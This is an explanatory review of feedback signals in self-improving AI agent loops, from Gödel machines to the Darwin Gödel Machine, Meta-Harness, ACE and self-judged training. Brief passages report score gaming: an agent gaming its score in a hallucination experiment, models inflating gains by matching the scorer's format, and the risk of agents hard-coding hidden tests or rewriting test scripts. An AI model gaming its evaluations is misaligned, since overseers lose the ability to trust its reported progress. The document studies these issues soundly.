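# Whether benchmark validation scores are enough feedback for a self-improving AI system

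## What a self-improvement loop is and what feedback does in it

A self-improving AI system changes its own code, prompts or model weights, then keeps running with the changes. A change may help, do nothing or do harm, and the system's stated reasons for making it are poor evidence of its effect. The system therefore needs a feedback signal, which is outside information that influences which changes it proposes or keeps. In most current systems, the signal comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. The system attempts the tasks before and after a change and usually keeps the version that scores higher. Whether these scores are enough depends on what they are used for and what the person running the system wants to improve.

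### The agent and its scaffold

Most of these systems are agents built around a large language model. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at time $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$. Here $\theta_t$ is the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold, often called a harness: the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. A model on its own takes in text and produces text. The scaffold lets it open files, run commands, look up its earlier steps, and stop.

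The survey counts a change as self-improvement only if it results from the agent's own activity and lasts in the agent's parameters or scaffold. Notes that an agent makes during one task and then discards do not qualify. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes improving the agent from improving the software it works on, which matters for coding agents because both consist of code. An agent that fixes a bug in a web server has improved itself only if some part of the agent also changed, later runs use that part, and those runs go better as a result.

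Self-improving systems don't always do their own editing. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) presents an agent that edits its own codebase, with no separate editor. Other loops use an outside model to make the edits, often because the agent's own model is too small. Changes to the scaffold are generally quicker to make and easier to undo than changes to the weights, and Zhou and colleagues find that practical products tend to use parts that people can inspect and edit.

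### One turn of the loop

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the loop into four stages: diagnose failures, propose edits, validate the result, and deploy it. Suppose, for example, that an agent fixes bugs in Python projects. It has a shell for running commands and an editor that can only replace whole files, roughly the tools that the self-improving coder in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with. The agent's owner has 200 bugs, each with tests that show whether a fix works, and splits them into groups of 40, 60 and 100.

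The agent tries to fix all 40 bugs and succeeds with 14. It then reads the logs of its 26 failures. In nine of those attempts, it had found the faulty function but dropped lines elsewhere when it rewrote a long file in full. It proposes a tool that replaces only a chosen range of lines.

Next it writes that tool into a copy of its own source code. The changed copy is a candidate, meaning the loop has not yet accepted it. A short trial checks whether the candidate starts and can still edit a file, and the loop discards it if it crashes. Shah and Kathrotia also require that the changed code run during validation. This is sensible because if the agent never calls its new tool, the tool cannot be the reason for a higher score.

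In the check that follows, the current version fixes 21 of the group of 60, and the candidate fixes 27. The evaluator is the program, model or person that produces such a score. Here it is a set of test scripts. Shah and Kathrotia would keep these scripts in read-only storage outside the agent's reach, so that the agent cannot pass by rewriting them.

The owner has set an acceptance gate in advance, a rule that a candidate must pass to replace the current system. Here, the candidate must fix at least three more bugs than the current system. It does, so it becomes the current system and the next turn starts from there. In that turn, the agent proposes adding an instruction to the prompt to rerun every test before finishing. The new candidate fixes 26 bugs, one fewer than the current system, so the loop drops it.

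Real gates differ in what they demand. *Self-Harness* (2026) promotes only those edits that satisfy a no-regression rule, which Shah and Kathrotia summarise as a gain on the training tasks with no loss on the validation tasks. Their own formula separates the goal from the gate:

$$\max_{h}\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le B, \quad G(h, h_0) = 1$$

Here $h$ is the scaffold, and $R$ is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. $C$ is the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, used on a task, and $B$ is a cap on that number. $G$ is the gate, which equals 1 only if the altered code runs and the new scaffold does no worse than the starting scaffold $h_0$ on tasks held back for validation. The expectation $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is taken over all tasks of the relevant kind, including those that nobody has collected, so a loop can't compute it and can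 only score a sample of tasks.

### Guiding, choosing and certifying

Suppose that after twenty turns the best version fixes 33 of the 60 bugs, or 55%, up from 35% at the start. The owner then runs the original and final agents once on the remaining 100 bugs, which no version has attempted before. The original fixes 36 and the final agent fixes 49. The owner can defend a gain of 13 percentage points, although the loop recorded a gain of 20.

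Feedback had three uses in that story. The agent used the logs of the 40 bugs to propose changes. These bugs are the feedback set, the tasks whose detailed results the system reads. Scores on the 60, the validation set, were used to choose between candidates. Scores on the 100, the sealed test set, were used to certify the final gain. The owner scores the test set only at the end, so it influences neither proposals nor choices.

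Feedback used for guidance can be rough, because if a misleading log leads to a bad candidate, the check can still reject it. Errors matter more when choosing between candidates, because a bad change that is accepted becomes part of the system and later changes build on it. Choosing therefore requires a fair comparison, with the same tasks, model and budget for both versions, though a single number per candidate may be enough. Certifying a system requires tasks that had no part in producing it, and a set of tasks no longer meets that requirement once somebody acts on its scores.

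*MESH-Harness* (2026), which searches over combinations of scaffold parts, states the condition that test data play no role in generating candidates, selecting them or deciding when to stop. The condition covers stopping because an owner who checks the test score each evening and halts the loop when the score is high has used the test set to choose the final system.

Few loops keep all three jobs separate. *RRSI* (2026) describes a common form in which the current scaffold runs on an "evolve set" and a model uses the results to propose changes. The loop then tests the candidates on the same evolve set and keeps the best one. Because the same tasks guide both the proposals and the selection, a change that merely suits those tasks looks good both when it is proposed and when it is tested.

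*VERSE* (2026) has separate training, validation and test tasks, but after each round it gives its editing model a short summary of the validation results. The summary covers the accuracy in every round so far, which tasks the last edit fixed or broke, whether each of those changes held on a rerun, and how often the scaffold's code raised errors. This helps the model make edits, but it means that the validation set is used to guide edits as well as to choose among them. *VERSE* acknowledges that validation accuracy can then overstate test accuracy.

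The worst arrangement uses one set of tasks to build updates, select candidates and report the final result. Zhou and colleagues warn that when related cases serve all three purposes, adaptation to the evaluator can be mistaken for general progress. They ask for the updated agent to be compared with a frozen copy of the old one, on held-out tasks and under matched conditions. The frozen copy matters as much as the held-out tasks, because without it an agent that only makes more attempts or uses more computation would also appear to have learned something.

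### From proof to measurement

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known theoretical design for a self-improving machine, which uses no benchmark. The Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with a formal description of its own hardware and initial code, of what it knows about its environment, and of a utility function $u$. A typical choice for $u$ is the reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. A search routine then generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a proof about that rewrite. It looks for a proof of one particular statement, the target theorem:

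$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{leave the code as it is and keep searching})$$

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code when it finds a proof that switching now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of adopting a better rewrite that the search might find later, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting. The proof also covers the consequences for all later self-changes, since these affect future reward. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal relative to the chosen utility function, provided that the axioms are consistent.

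Schmidhuber preferred proofs to trials because a machine that lives only once cannot test a way of behaving over its whole life and then go back to try another. A proof could show beforehand which is better. But as Schmidhuber acknowledges, the machine must then ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time and memory. For a language model with billions of parameters, nobody knows how to write a useful proof that a new editing tool will help. Zhang and colleagues call such proofs impossible in practice and use coding benchmarks instead.

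Self-improvement loops already used measurement before 2003. Schmidhuber's own success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, let a learning system modify itself and undid modifications that had not led to faster reward over the system's lifetime. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, rewrote its own rules of thumb, but according to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on a human evaluator, who read the output and removed unproductive rules.

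Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, kept the self-reference and dropped the proof. Their agent reads and rewrites its own program while it runs, including the routine that decides how to rewrite. What they count as environmental feedback is a utility function $U$ that takes an environment and the agent's current policy, its way of solving tasks, and returns a real number:

$$r_t = U(\mathcal{E}, \pi_t), \qquad (\pi_{t+1}, I_{t+1}) = I_t(\pi_t, I_t, r_t, g)$$

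Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the environment, $\pi$ the policy, $I$ the procedure that makes the updates and $g$ the goal in words. The procedure uses the score $r_t$ to rewrite both the policy and itself. According to the paper, a validation set can supply the feedback in practice, and one did so in the experiments. For three benchmarks, covering reading comprehension, multilingual mathematics and general knowledge, the agent had 128 validation questions, with 800 others for the final test. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it had 32 validation questions and 166 test questions. The agent went through six independent cycles on each benchmark, with at most 30 iterations per cycle.

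The formula leaves out some of the feedback. The agent's instructions also suggest case studies of validation examples with low scores, so the validation questions served both to guide the agent and to choose between versions. Only the test questions were kept separate from both uses.

The gains on those test questions were uneven. The agent started with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. That method scored 28.0% on the mathematics benchmark, and the agent's final method scored 64.2% with the same underlying model. On GPQA, the scores were 29.2% and 34.9%, each with an error margin of about three points on either side, so the intervals slightly overlap. A validation set of 32 questions is also imprecise, because a single answer changes the score by about three points.

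Gödel Agent has no fixed test for accepting updates. An update takes effect when the agent writes it, and the agent then judges whether to go on, try something else or return to an earlier version. Yin and colleagues ran 100 trials on the mathematics benchmark. Performance dropped at some point in 92 of them, the program ended unexpectedly in four, and 14 finished below the starting method. If its axioms were sound, the Gödel machine would have made none of those harmful changes, but it might well have made no changes at all.

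Replacing the proof with a validation score gives up scope as well as certainty. The score measures only how one version performed on some tasks, while the target theorem covers all future reward, including the effects of later self-changes. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and leaves even candidates' task scores out of the loop.

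### Four meanings of "enough"

Whether a benchmark score is enough feedback depends on the purpose of the loop. The least demanding purpose is to raise the score on the tasks in the loop. Here the validation score measures the goal directly, apart from random variation between runs. An owner whose agent performs the same fifty jobs every night may want nothing else. For that owner, a note in the prompt that one project keeps its tests in an odd folder would be a real improvement, even though it would help no one else.

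Most people want success on new tasks of the same kind, such as next month's bugs in similar Python projects. *MESH-Harness* calls the validation score an observed estimate of this unknown quantity. Its accuracy depends on the number of validation tasks and on how heavily the loop has already used them.

An improvement on one task may not extend to other abilities. Yin and colleagues also ran Gödel Agent on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. After six failed attempts to improve its use of a language model, the agent abandoned that method and wrote an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle. Such a program should handle new puzzles just as well, but it can't help with any other task. Evidence of a broader gain has to come from different tasks. *VERSE* provides some variety by testing on 108 Python tasks and 107 newer ones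 across five programming languages, only 20 of them in Python, though all of these are still programming tasks.

The most ambitious meaning of self-improvement is that the system becomes better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues assume that a coding agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, because editing its own scaffold is a coding task. The assumption is plausible, but a score on bug fixes does not test it. A direct test would give the old and new versions the same budget for producing further changes and compare the changes each produces. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey not yet peer reviewed, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish task gains, retained capabilities and better update procedures, and argue that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. They find that some systems have improved the way they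 produce later updates in limited settings, but none has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

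## What the feedback signal has to tell the system

A validation score of 27 out of 60 is enough to rank one version of an agent above another that scored 21, but it doesn't show what to change next. Feedback signals differ in how much information they carry, and this difference matters most when the system has to propose a change.

### From one bit to a full record

The smallest signal is a single bit that indicates whether the candidate is better than the current system. That is enough to decide whether to accept the candidate, but it doesn't show how much better the candidate is, on which tasks or why, so the system has to guess at its next change. Receiving so little information also gives the loop less chance to overfit to the validation tasks. Another one-bit signal is whether the changed code starts and runs, and some loops use only that.

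A total score conveys slightly more. With 60 tasks there are 61 possible totals, so the score carries at most $\log_2 61 \approx 5.9$ bits. It can rank many candidates and show how large a gain is, but very different candidates can have the same total. For example, the score rises from 21 to 27 if a candidate fixes six new bugs and still fixes all the old ones, or if it fixes fifteen new bugs but fails on nine that the current system fixes.

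A pass or fail result for each task, up to 60 bits here, distinguishes those two candidates. The loop can use these results to reject a change that broke a task that used to pass, and the system can identify which failures to study. But the results don't show why a task failed. A bug may remain because the agent never found the faulty function, or because it found the function and ran out of steps.

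Execution output and traces, which record commands, error messages and intermediate steps, begin to show why a system failed. Zhou and colleagues point out that compiler messages and stack traces narrow down a failure, while the agent's log preserves the searches, edits and retries that came before a patch. In the Python agent example, only the logs could show that the agent had dropped lines while rewriting long files. Traces are useful for proposing changes but are a poor basis for accepting them, since a run can look orderly and still end in a wrong answer.

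A written critique adds an explanation. A human reviewer can supply facts that no log contains, for example that users depend on behaviour the agent mistook for a bug and changed. A model that writes its critique from the logs alone adds an interpretation but no new facts about the run, and it may leave out an important detail. An owner who uses critiques to choose between candidates needs to know how often the critic is wrong.

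The system's own judgement doesn't fit on this scale because, whether it is one bit or an essay long, it adds no outside information. Strictly, it is a substitute for feedback, and whether it can work as one depends on how well the model recognises good work compared with how well it produces it.

### What traces add to scores

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the richer signals help. Meta-Harness is a loop in which a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, rewrites the scaffold around a second model whose weights stay fixed. The loop saves each candidate scaffold's source code, scores and execution traces in a folder, and the coding agent searches these folders with ordinary file commands before writing the next candidate.

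For the comparison, the fixed model had to classify texts to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the starting chemicals for a given product. The full loop ran for 20 iterations, with two candidates in each. Lee and colleagues then varied what the coding agent could see.

| What the coding agent could see | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Candidates better than the bare model |
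|---|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

With full traces, the median candidate beat the best candidate from either of the other versions. Summaries by a language model made almost no difference to the median, and Lee and colleagues suspect that they removed the details needed for diagnosis. In a control from the same paper, the coding agent produced independent rewrites of the starting scaffold without learning from earlier ones, and the best reached 44.2%, three points above the best candidate from the version with only scores. This suggests that scores gave the agent very little useful information, even though it could also read the code of every earlier candidate. It isn't evidence that scores did harm, because a three-point gap between two "best" results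 may well be luck.

These accuracies come from the search set, the same tasks that supplied the feedback, so some of the advantage could come from adaptation to those tasks. On separate test data, the scaffold selected by the full version still scored higher than the best hand-designed scaffold in the comparison, at 48.6% against 40.9%. The experiment also used a single, very capable coding agent. A weaker one might struggle to find what it needs in so much material. In the most demanding setting, one evaluation could produce 10 million tokens of logs, and the agent opened a median of 82 files per iteration.

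Another of the paper's experiments, on command-line tasks, shows how traces help. Two early candidates each combined a sensible structural repair with a rewritten prompt, and both scored worse than before. From the scores alone, the repairs would have looked like mistakes. The coding agent compared the records, noticed that both candidates shared the prompt changes, and tried the repairs without them. It later tried a safer change that only added to the existing scaffold, and this became the run's best candidate.

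### When the feedback is unreliable

More text helps only if it is true often enough. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Agentic Context Engineering* (they are a different group from the one behind the *Darwin Gödel Machine*). Their method, ACE, leaves the model's weights alone and builds up a playbook of short notes that becomes part of the prompt. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, plays three roles. The generator attempts a task, the reflector extracts lessons from the attempt, and the curator turns the lessons into notes. In some runs the reflector saw the correct answers, known as ground-truth labels, and in others it had only the attempt and whatever the environment returned.

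On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated applications such as email, labels made little difference to the score. The agent averaged 42.4% without a playbook, 57.2% with a playbook built without labels, and 59.4% with one built from labelled tasks. Failed code produces an error, so the run itself showed the reflector much of what had gone wrong.

Results on the two financial benchmarks were more mixed. In FiNER, the model labels items in company filings using 139 categories. In Formula, it applies financial formulas to compute an answer. ACE built its playbook either offline, from training tasks before the test, or online, by learning from each test task after attempting it.

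| Playbook | Correct answers shown to the reflector | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| Offline | Yes | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| Offline | No | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Online | Yes | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| Online | No | 67.3% | 78.5% |

A wrong tag on FiNER raises no error. Without labels, the offline gain there almost vanished, and online learning made the model 3.4 points worse. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method that also keeps notes, lowered scores on both benchmarks when it ran online without labels. Zhang and colleagues explain that false lessons can pollute the prompt when there are no labels or execution results to correct them.

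Formula fits this explanation less well. ACE gained almost as much there without labels as with them, and in the online setting it scored two points higher without them. A model may spot a faulty calculation on rereading more easily than a wrong tag, but these results aren't enough to tell. When the researchers deliberately fed ACE noisy and harmful reflections, it still scored above the base model unless every update was adversarial. Occasional bad lessons therefore seem tolerable, but FiNER shows that a steady supply of lessons that can't be checked is more dangerous.

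### Conditions on a usable signal

To be useful, a signal must first track the skill the owner cares about. Zhou and colleagues note that a passing test checks only selected behaviour, and that working code may still be badly written or insecure. If a loop receives only test results, nothing in its feedback discourages either fault.

The signal must also separate real differences from noise. Suppose an agent fixes 40% of bugs on average. On 60 bugs it will fix about 24, with a standard deviation of up to $\sqrt{60 \times 0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 3.8$. A gate that requires a candidate to fix three more bugs than the current system will therefore accept some candidates that are no better.

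The feedback also has to cover qualities that must not get worse. A loop that measures only accuracy will accept a candidate that solves more tasks by using five times as much computation. Meta-Harness records both accuracy and the amount of text that each scaffold adds to the prompt, and keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both counts. The classification scaffold it selected added 11,400 tokens on average, against 50,800 for ACE. An owner has to identify any other qualities that matter and measure them from the start, because the loop can't prevent an unmeasured quality from getting worse.

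The system must not be able to alter the signal. Read-only storage protects test scripts, but it doesn't help if the evaluator is the model that the loop is training, because every update also changes the evaluator.

Finally, the owner has to be able to afford to collect the signal thousands of times, and this condition conflicts with the first. The feedback that best tracks the intended skill usually comes from the real setting, such as the customer's repository, the physical robot, or the live website. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a paper from three research groups in China and Singapore, supports using such feedback. It argues that an agent that learns only from fixed data stays within what the data cover, whereas the real environment responds to whatever the agent tries, including things nobody thought to record.

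The same paper then argues against relying on the real environment alone. Trials there are slow and expensive, and nobody can run ten thousand copies of a robot in parallel. Some mistakes are permanent, as when a web agent deletes a file or sends a message. The agent also sees the result only after acting, so it can't compare options beforehand. The paper proposes a proxy, a cheaper stand-in built from real data or experience that the agent can query freely, but warns that a confidently wrong proxy can be worse than none.

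A benchmark made from past bugs is a proxy of this kind. Its owner can reset it, copy it and run it overnight, and its bugs are real. But the benchmark is fixed, so it can't give feedback on agent behavior that its tests don't cover.

### How far a model can learn from its own judgement

The easiest evaluator to use is the model itself, which needs no labels and is always available. But according to *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model can improve from its own judgement only to the extent that it judges answers better than it produces them. The paper calls this difference the generation-verification gap.

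Let $f$ be the model that generates answers, $x$ a question drawn from a set of tasks with distribution $\mu$, and $u(x,y)$ the true value of answer $y$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's average performance is

$$J(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\,[u(x,y)].$$

A verifier $g$ can't see $u$. It gives each answer its own score $\hat{u}_g(x,y)$, and a weighting rule $w$ turns the score into a weight. The simplest rule keeps answers above a threshold and throws the rest away. Reweighting the model's answers gives a new distribution,

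$$f[w(\hat{u}_g)](y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat{u}_g(x,y)),$$

and the gap is the improvement that this reweighting brings:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f).$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose 30% of its answers to a problem are correct, and that as a verifier it passes 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 24% of all answers are correct and pass, and 28% are wrong and pass. So $24/52 \approx 46\%$ of the answers that pass are correct, compared with 30% of all answers, and the gap is about 16 percentage points. If the verifier passed wrong answers as often as correct ones, the gap would be zero no matter how many answers the model generated.

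Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example, that is 16 of a possible 70 points, or 23%. They need this version because a 99% accurate model can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be hard to detect.

The filtered answers then become training data. If the trained model performs within $\varepsilon$ of the filtered distribution, the gain from one round is within $\varepsilon$ of the gap. In this scheme, training can copy the results of good judgement into the weights, but it has no other source of correctness.

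Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per question from several families of open models and having the models score them. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every verification method, although they got some problems right. On four Qwen-2 models, single methods gave gaps of 0.2 to 5.3 points. Keeping only the answers that passed two different methods raised the largest gap to 7.7 points.

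The gap varied greatly with the kind of task. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, but its gap was under a third of a point, and no Qwen-2 model's gap reached one point. This makes sense, since a model can't check an answer against a fact it never learned. The largest model solved only 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles, but selecting among its own solutions added 17 points. The smaller models gained nothing on sudoku, even though checking a finished grid is much easier in principle than filling one in.

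Repeating the process didn't help for long. On grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of every size tested. The answers also became less varied, and a model given many attempts at a problem was less likely to get at least one right. Song and colleagues suspect that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training gradually removed them.

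They also showed that, after one round, two of the models had improved by more than the gap allowed. The extra improvement came from learning to write answers in the format the scoring program expected. From the benchmark score alone, the whole gain would have looked like better reasoning.

### From self-correction to self-selection

An earlier result had made self-judgement look close to useless. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. The models changed right answers to wrong ones so often that their accuracy fell. After two rounds, GPT-4 had dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on grade-school mathematics, and GPT-3.5 from 75.9% to 74.7%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

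Previous papers had reported that self-correction worked. Huang and colleagues traced the difference to those papers' use of correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When they did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on the mathematics problems and 89.7% on the common-sense test. With one bit of outside information per answer, self-correction raised accuracy instead of lowering it, mainly because the model no longer revised answers that were already right. Huang and colleagues objected that anyone who has the correct answers has little need of the model. That is fair for a system in use, but a self-improving system can practise on tasks with known answers and apply what it learns to others.

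Both the models and the methods have changed since then. Huang and colleagues asked a model to revise a single answer, which risks replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Later methods tend to generate many answers and select among them. In *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025), GPT-4o-mini checked its own answers from several angles, and its results improved by 7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 8% on the hardest part of the GPQA science questions. The method did not substantially improve results on HumanEval, a programming test. *Multi-Agent Verification* chose the combination of checks that performed best on validation data, so the method did use some outside information.

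Models have also become better judges. Song and colleagues found that, with a suitable verification method, the relative gap grew steadily with the compute used to train a model. All of their models date from before 2025, so the gap sizes they measured are probably out of date, but the limit follows from the definition and so applies to newer models too.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

Research reports and short stories can't be checked against a list of correct answers. One response is to turn the task into something a program can check. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) does this with a version of the party game *Who Is the Spy?*, in which one player secretly holds different information from the others. A program that knows the roles can check the outcome, and playing well requires skills that also matter for writing and summarising. The paper reports better results than existing self-improvement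 methods on summarisation and creative writing. Mathematical reasoning also improved, by 9% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 6% for one with 8 billion. The approach depends on the game and the real task requiring largely the same abilities.

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the open-ended task and has the model judge the output. Its method, MASS, is meant for research in which human experts can't reliably assess the output or feedback comes too slowly. The paper mentions fusion research, where a single plasma study may take more than 120 million hours of processor time.

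MASS uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, for every role in an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, copies of the model work on a research task as a team, following a written workflow that assigns their roles and specifies which results they pass to each other. The model compares the team's output with the best output so far, keeps the workflow if it judges the new output better, and uses its own comments to write the next workflow. In the outer loop, the model runs the best workflow for each task 18 times and ranks the results by comparing them in pairs. It then trains on the records of the top 15, with the workflow removed from the prompt. This is meant to teach the model to work that way without instructions.

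The researchers ran two such cycles on eight tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. To test for improvement, they had two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compare the new model's work with the original's on three tasks not used in training. These judges preferred the new model's work in 53.9% of decided comparisons after one cycle and in 69.9% after two. When the model acted as evaluator, its agreement with the same judges rose from 73% to 93%.

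The paper's "accuracy" is agreement with other language models, and two models can both prefer a report that is well organised but wrong. A higher rate shows that the model's preferences have moved closer to those of stronger models, which is useful if those preferences are good. It can't show that the finance report's trading strategy would make money.

Public benchmarks provide evidence from outside that circle. Over two cycles, the model's score rose from about 29% to 32% on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-driven research tasks, and from 1.58 to 2.40 on MLR-Bench, which covers machine-learning research. The change on a data-science benchmark, from 0.473 to 0.482, was smaller than the variation between runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, its score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%. The benefits of self-judged training therefore carried over to some research tasks not used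 in the loop, but unevenly.

Lee, Xu and colleagues also came close to directly testing whether the model had become better at improving itself. They had the original model carry out its own workflows and those written by the version trained for one cycle. The outside judges preferred the results from the trained version's workflows 64% of the time. Because the same model carried out both sets, better execution can't explain the difference. However, the 12 tasks included the eight that the trained version had learned from, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with them.

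In a further experiment, replacing only the evaluator with GPT-5.5 sped up the search for good workflows less than also replacing the model that wrote the workflows. Lee, Xu and colleagues conclude that proposing changes can limit the speed of such a loop more than judging them does. Their conclusion is about how soon the loop finds work that other models prefer, so an owner who needs to know whether the research is correct still has to rerun the analysis, carry out the experiment or ask someone who can check it.

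## Selecting changes by benchmark score

The best-known loop that selects changes by benchmark score is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which Zhang and colleagues replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with coding tests. The score measures how well an agent solves coding tasks, but the loop also uses it as a proxy for how well the agent will rewrite itself, which nobody measures during the run.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

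The machine keeps a growing archive of agents, starting with a single simple one. The language models behind the agents stay fixed, so only the scaffold changes. A run lasts 80 iterations. In each one, the machine picks a parent from the archive, the parent writes a changed copy of its own code, and the machine scores the copy on a benchmark.

The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. A low score doesn't keep it out, but it does make the copy less likely to become a parent later. For agent $i$, let $\alpha_i$ be its score between 0 and 1, and $n_i$ the number of its children that can still edit code. The machine computes

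$$s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{s_i}{1+n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of picking agent $i$. The first formula strongly favours high scores: $s_i$ is 0.05 for an agent that solves 20% of its tasks, 0.27 at 40% and 0.50 at 50%. Dividing by $1+n_i$ then favours agents with few children. An agent at 50% with nine working children has a weight of 0.05, about the same as a childless agent at 20%. Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

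A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a benchmark task that the parent failed, including the parent's log, its attempted fix, the hidden tests and the test results. It then proposes one improvement to the parent's general coding ability, written as a GitHub issue, the format programmers use to report bugs and request features. The parent implements the improvement in its own code.

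Because o1 has access to the hidden tests, its proposals could lead an agent to hard-code the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this, although an agent did game its score in a separate experiment on hallucination.

Agents are scored in stages to save money. The main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects that human reviewers have judged solvable. A new agent first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. It goes on to another 140 only if it solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two. Even so, 60 tasks cost about $350 per agent, and a full run costs about $22,000 and takes two weeks.

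Of the 60 tasks, 35 come from the web framework Django and 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx. For most agents, the chance of becoming a parent therefore depends on how well they repair these two codebases.

### What the search found

Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the machine on Polyglot, a set of mostly single-file exercises in six programming languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the smaller gain on the full benchmark suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the 50 tasks or due to luck. There is no such check on the SWE-bench score, which comes from tasks used in the search.

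The changes look useful beyond any one task. The agents learned to view part of a file and replace specific text instead of rewriting the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and having another model choose the best.

To find out which parts of the machine mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
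| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always builds on the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, the agents still improved even though the editor stayed the same. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full machine. More than half of the gain therefore required no self-improvement in the strict sense. The remaining points are evidence that better agents also make better editors. Further evidence is that 51.3% of new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code in the full machine, compared with 32.5% with the fixed editor.

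The version without an archive made almost no progress because it had to build on its latest change even when that change did harm. It ignored scores altogether, so it can't show whether weaker agents are worth keeping. The greedy version is better evidence on that question because it used the same scores as the full machine but always built on the top scorer. It finished about 10 points behind the full machine on SWE-bench and 8 behind on Polyglot.

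The history of the best SWE-bench agent fits this result. Two of its ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A greedy search would not have built on either, but the machine later built a better agent from each.

These comparisons would be stronger with more runs. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full machine on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The gaps on Polyglot are several times larger than this standard deviation. The run-to-run variation on SWE-bench is unknown.

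### Whether the gains carried over

The best SWE-bench agent's scaffold was developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also helped other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the improved agent 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%.

The improvements to the Polyglot agent barely transferred to other models. The Darwin Gödel Machine had developed that agent with o3-mini, and its score rose only from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count these results as transfer, but each gain is just over one percentage point. Perhaps the changes mainly repaired weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

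Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the 30.7% scored by the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. Transfer between programming languages was better. An agent developed only on Python exercises did about as well in the other languages as one developed on all six.

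All these tests measure how well the improved agents solve coding tasks. None measures how well they would go on to rewrite themselves.

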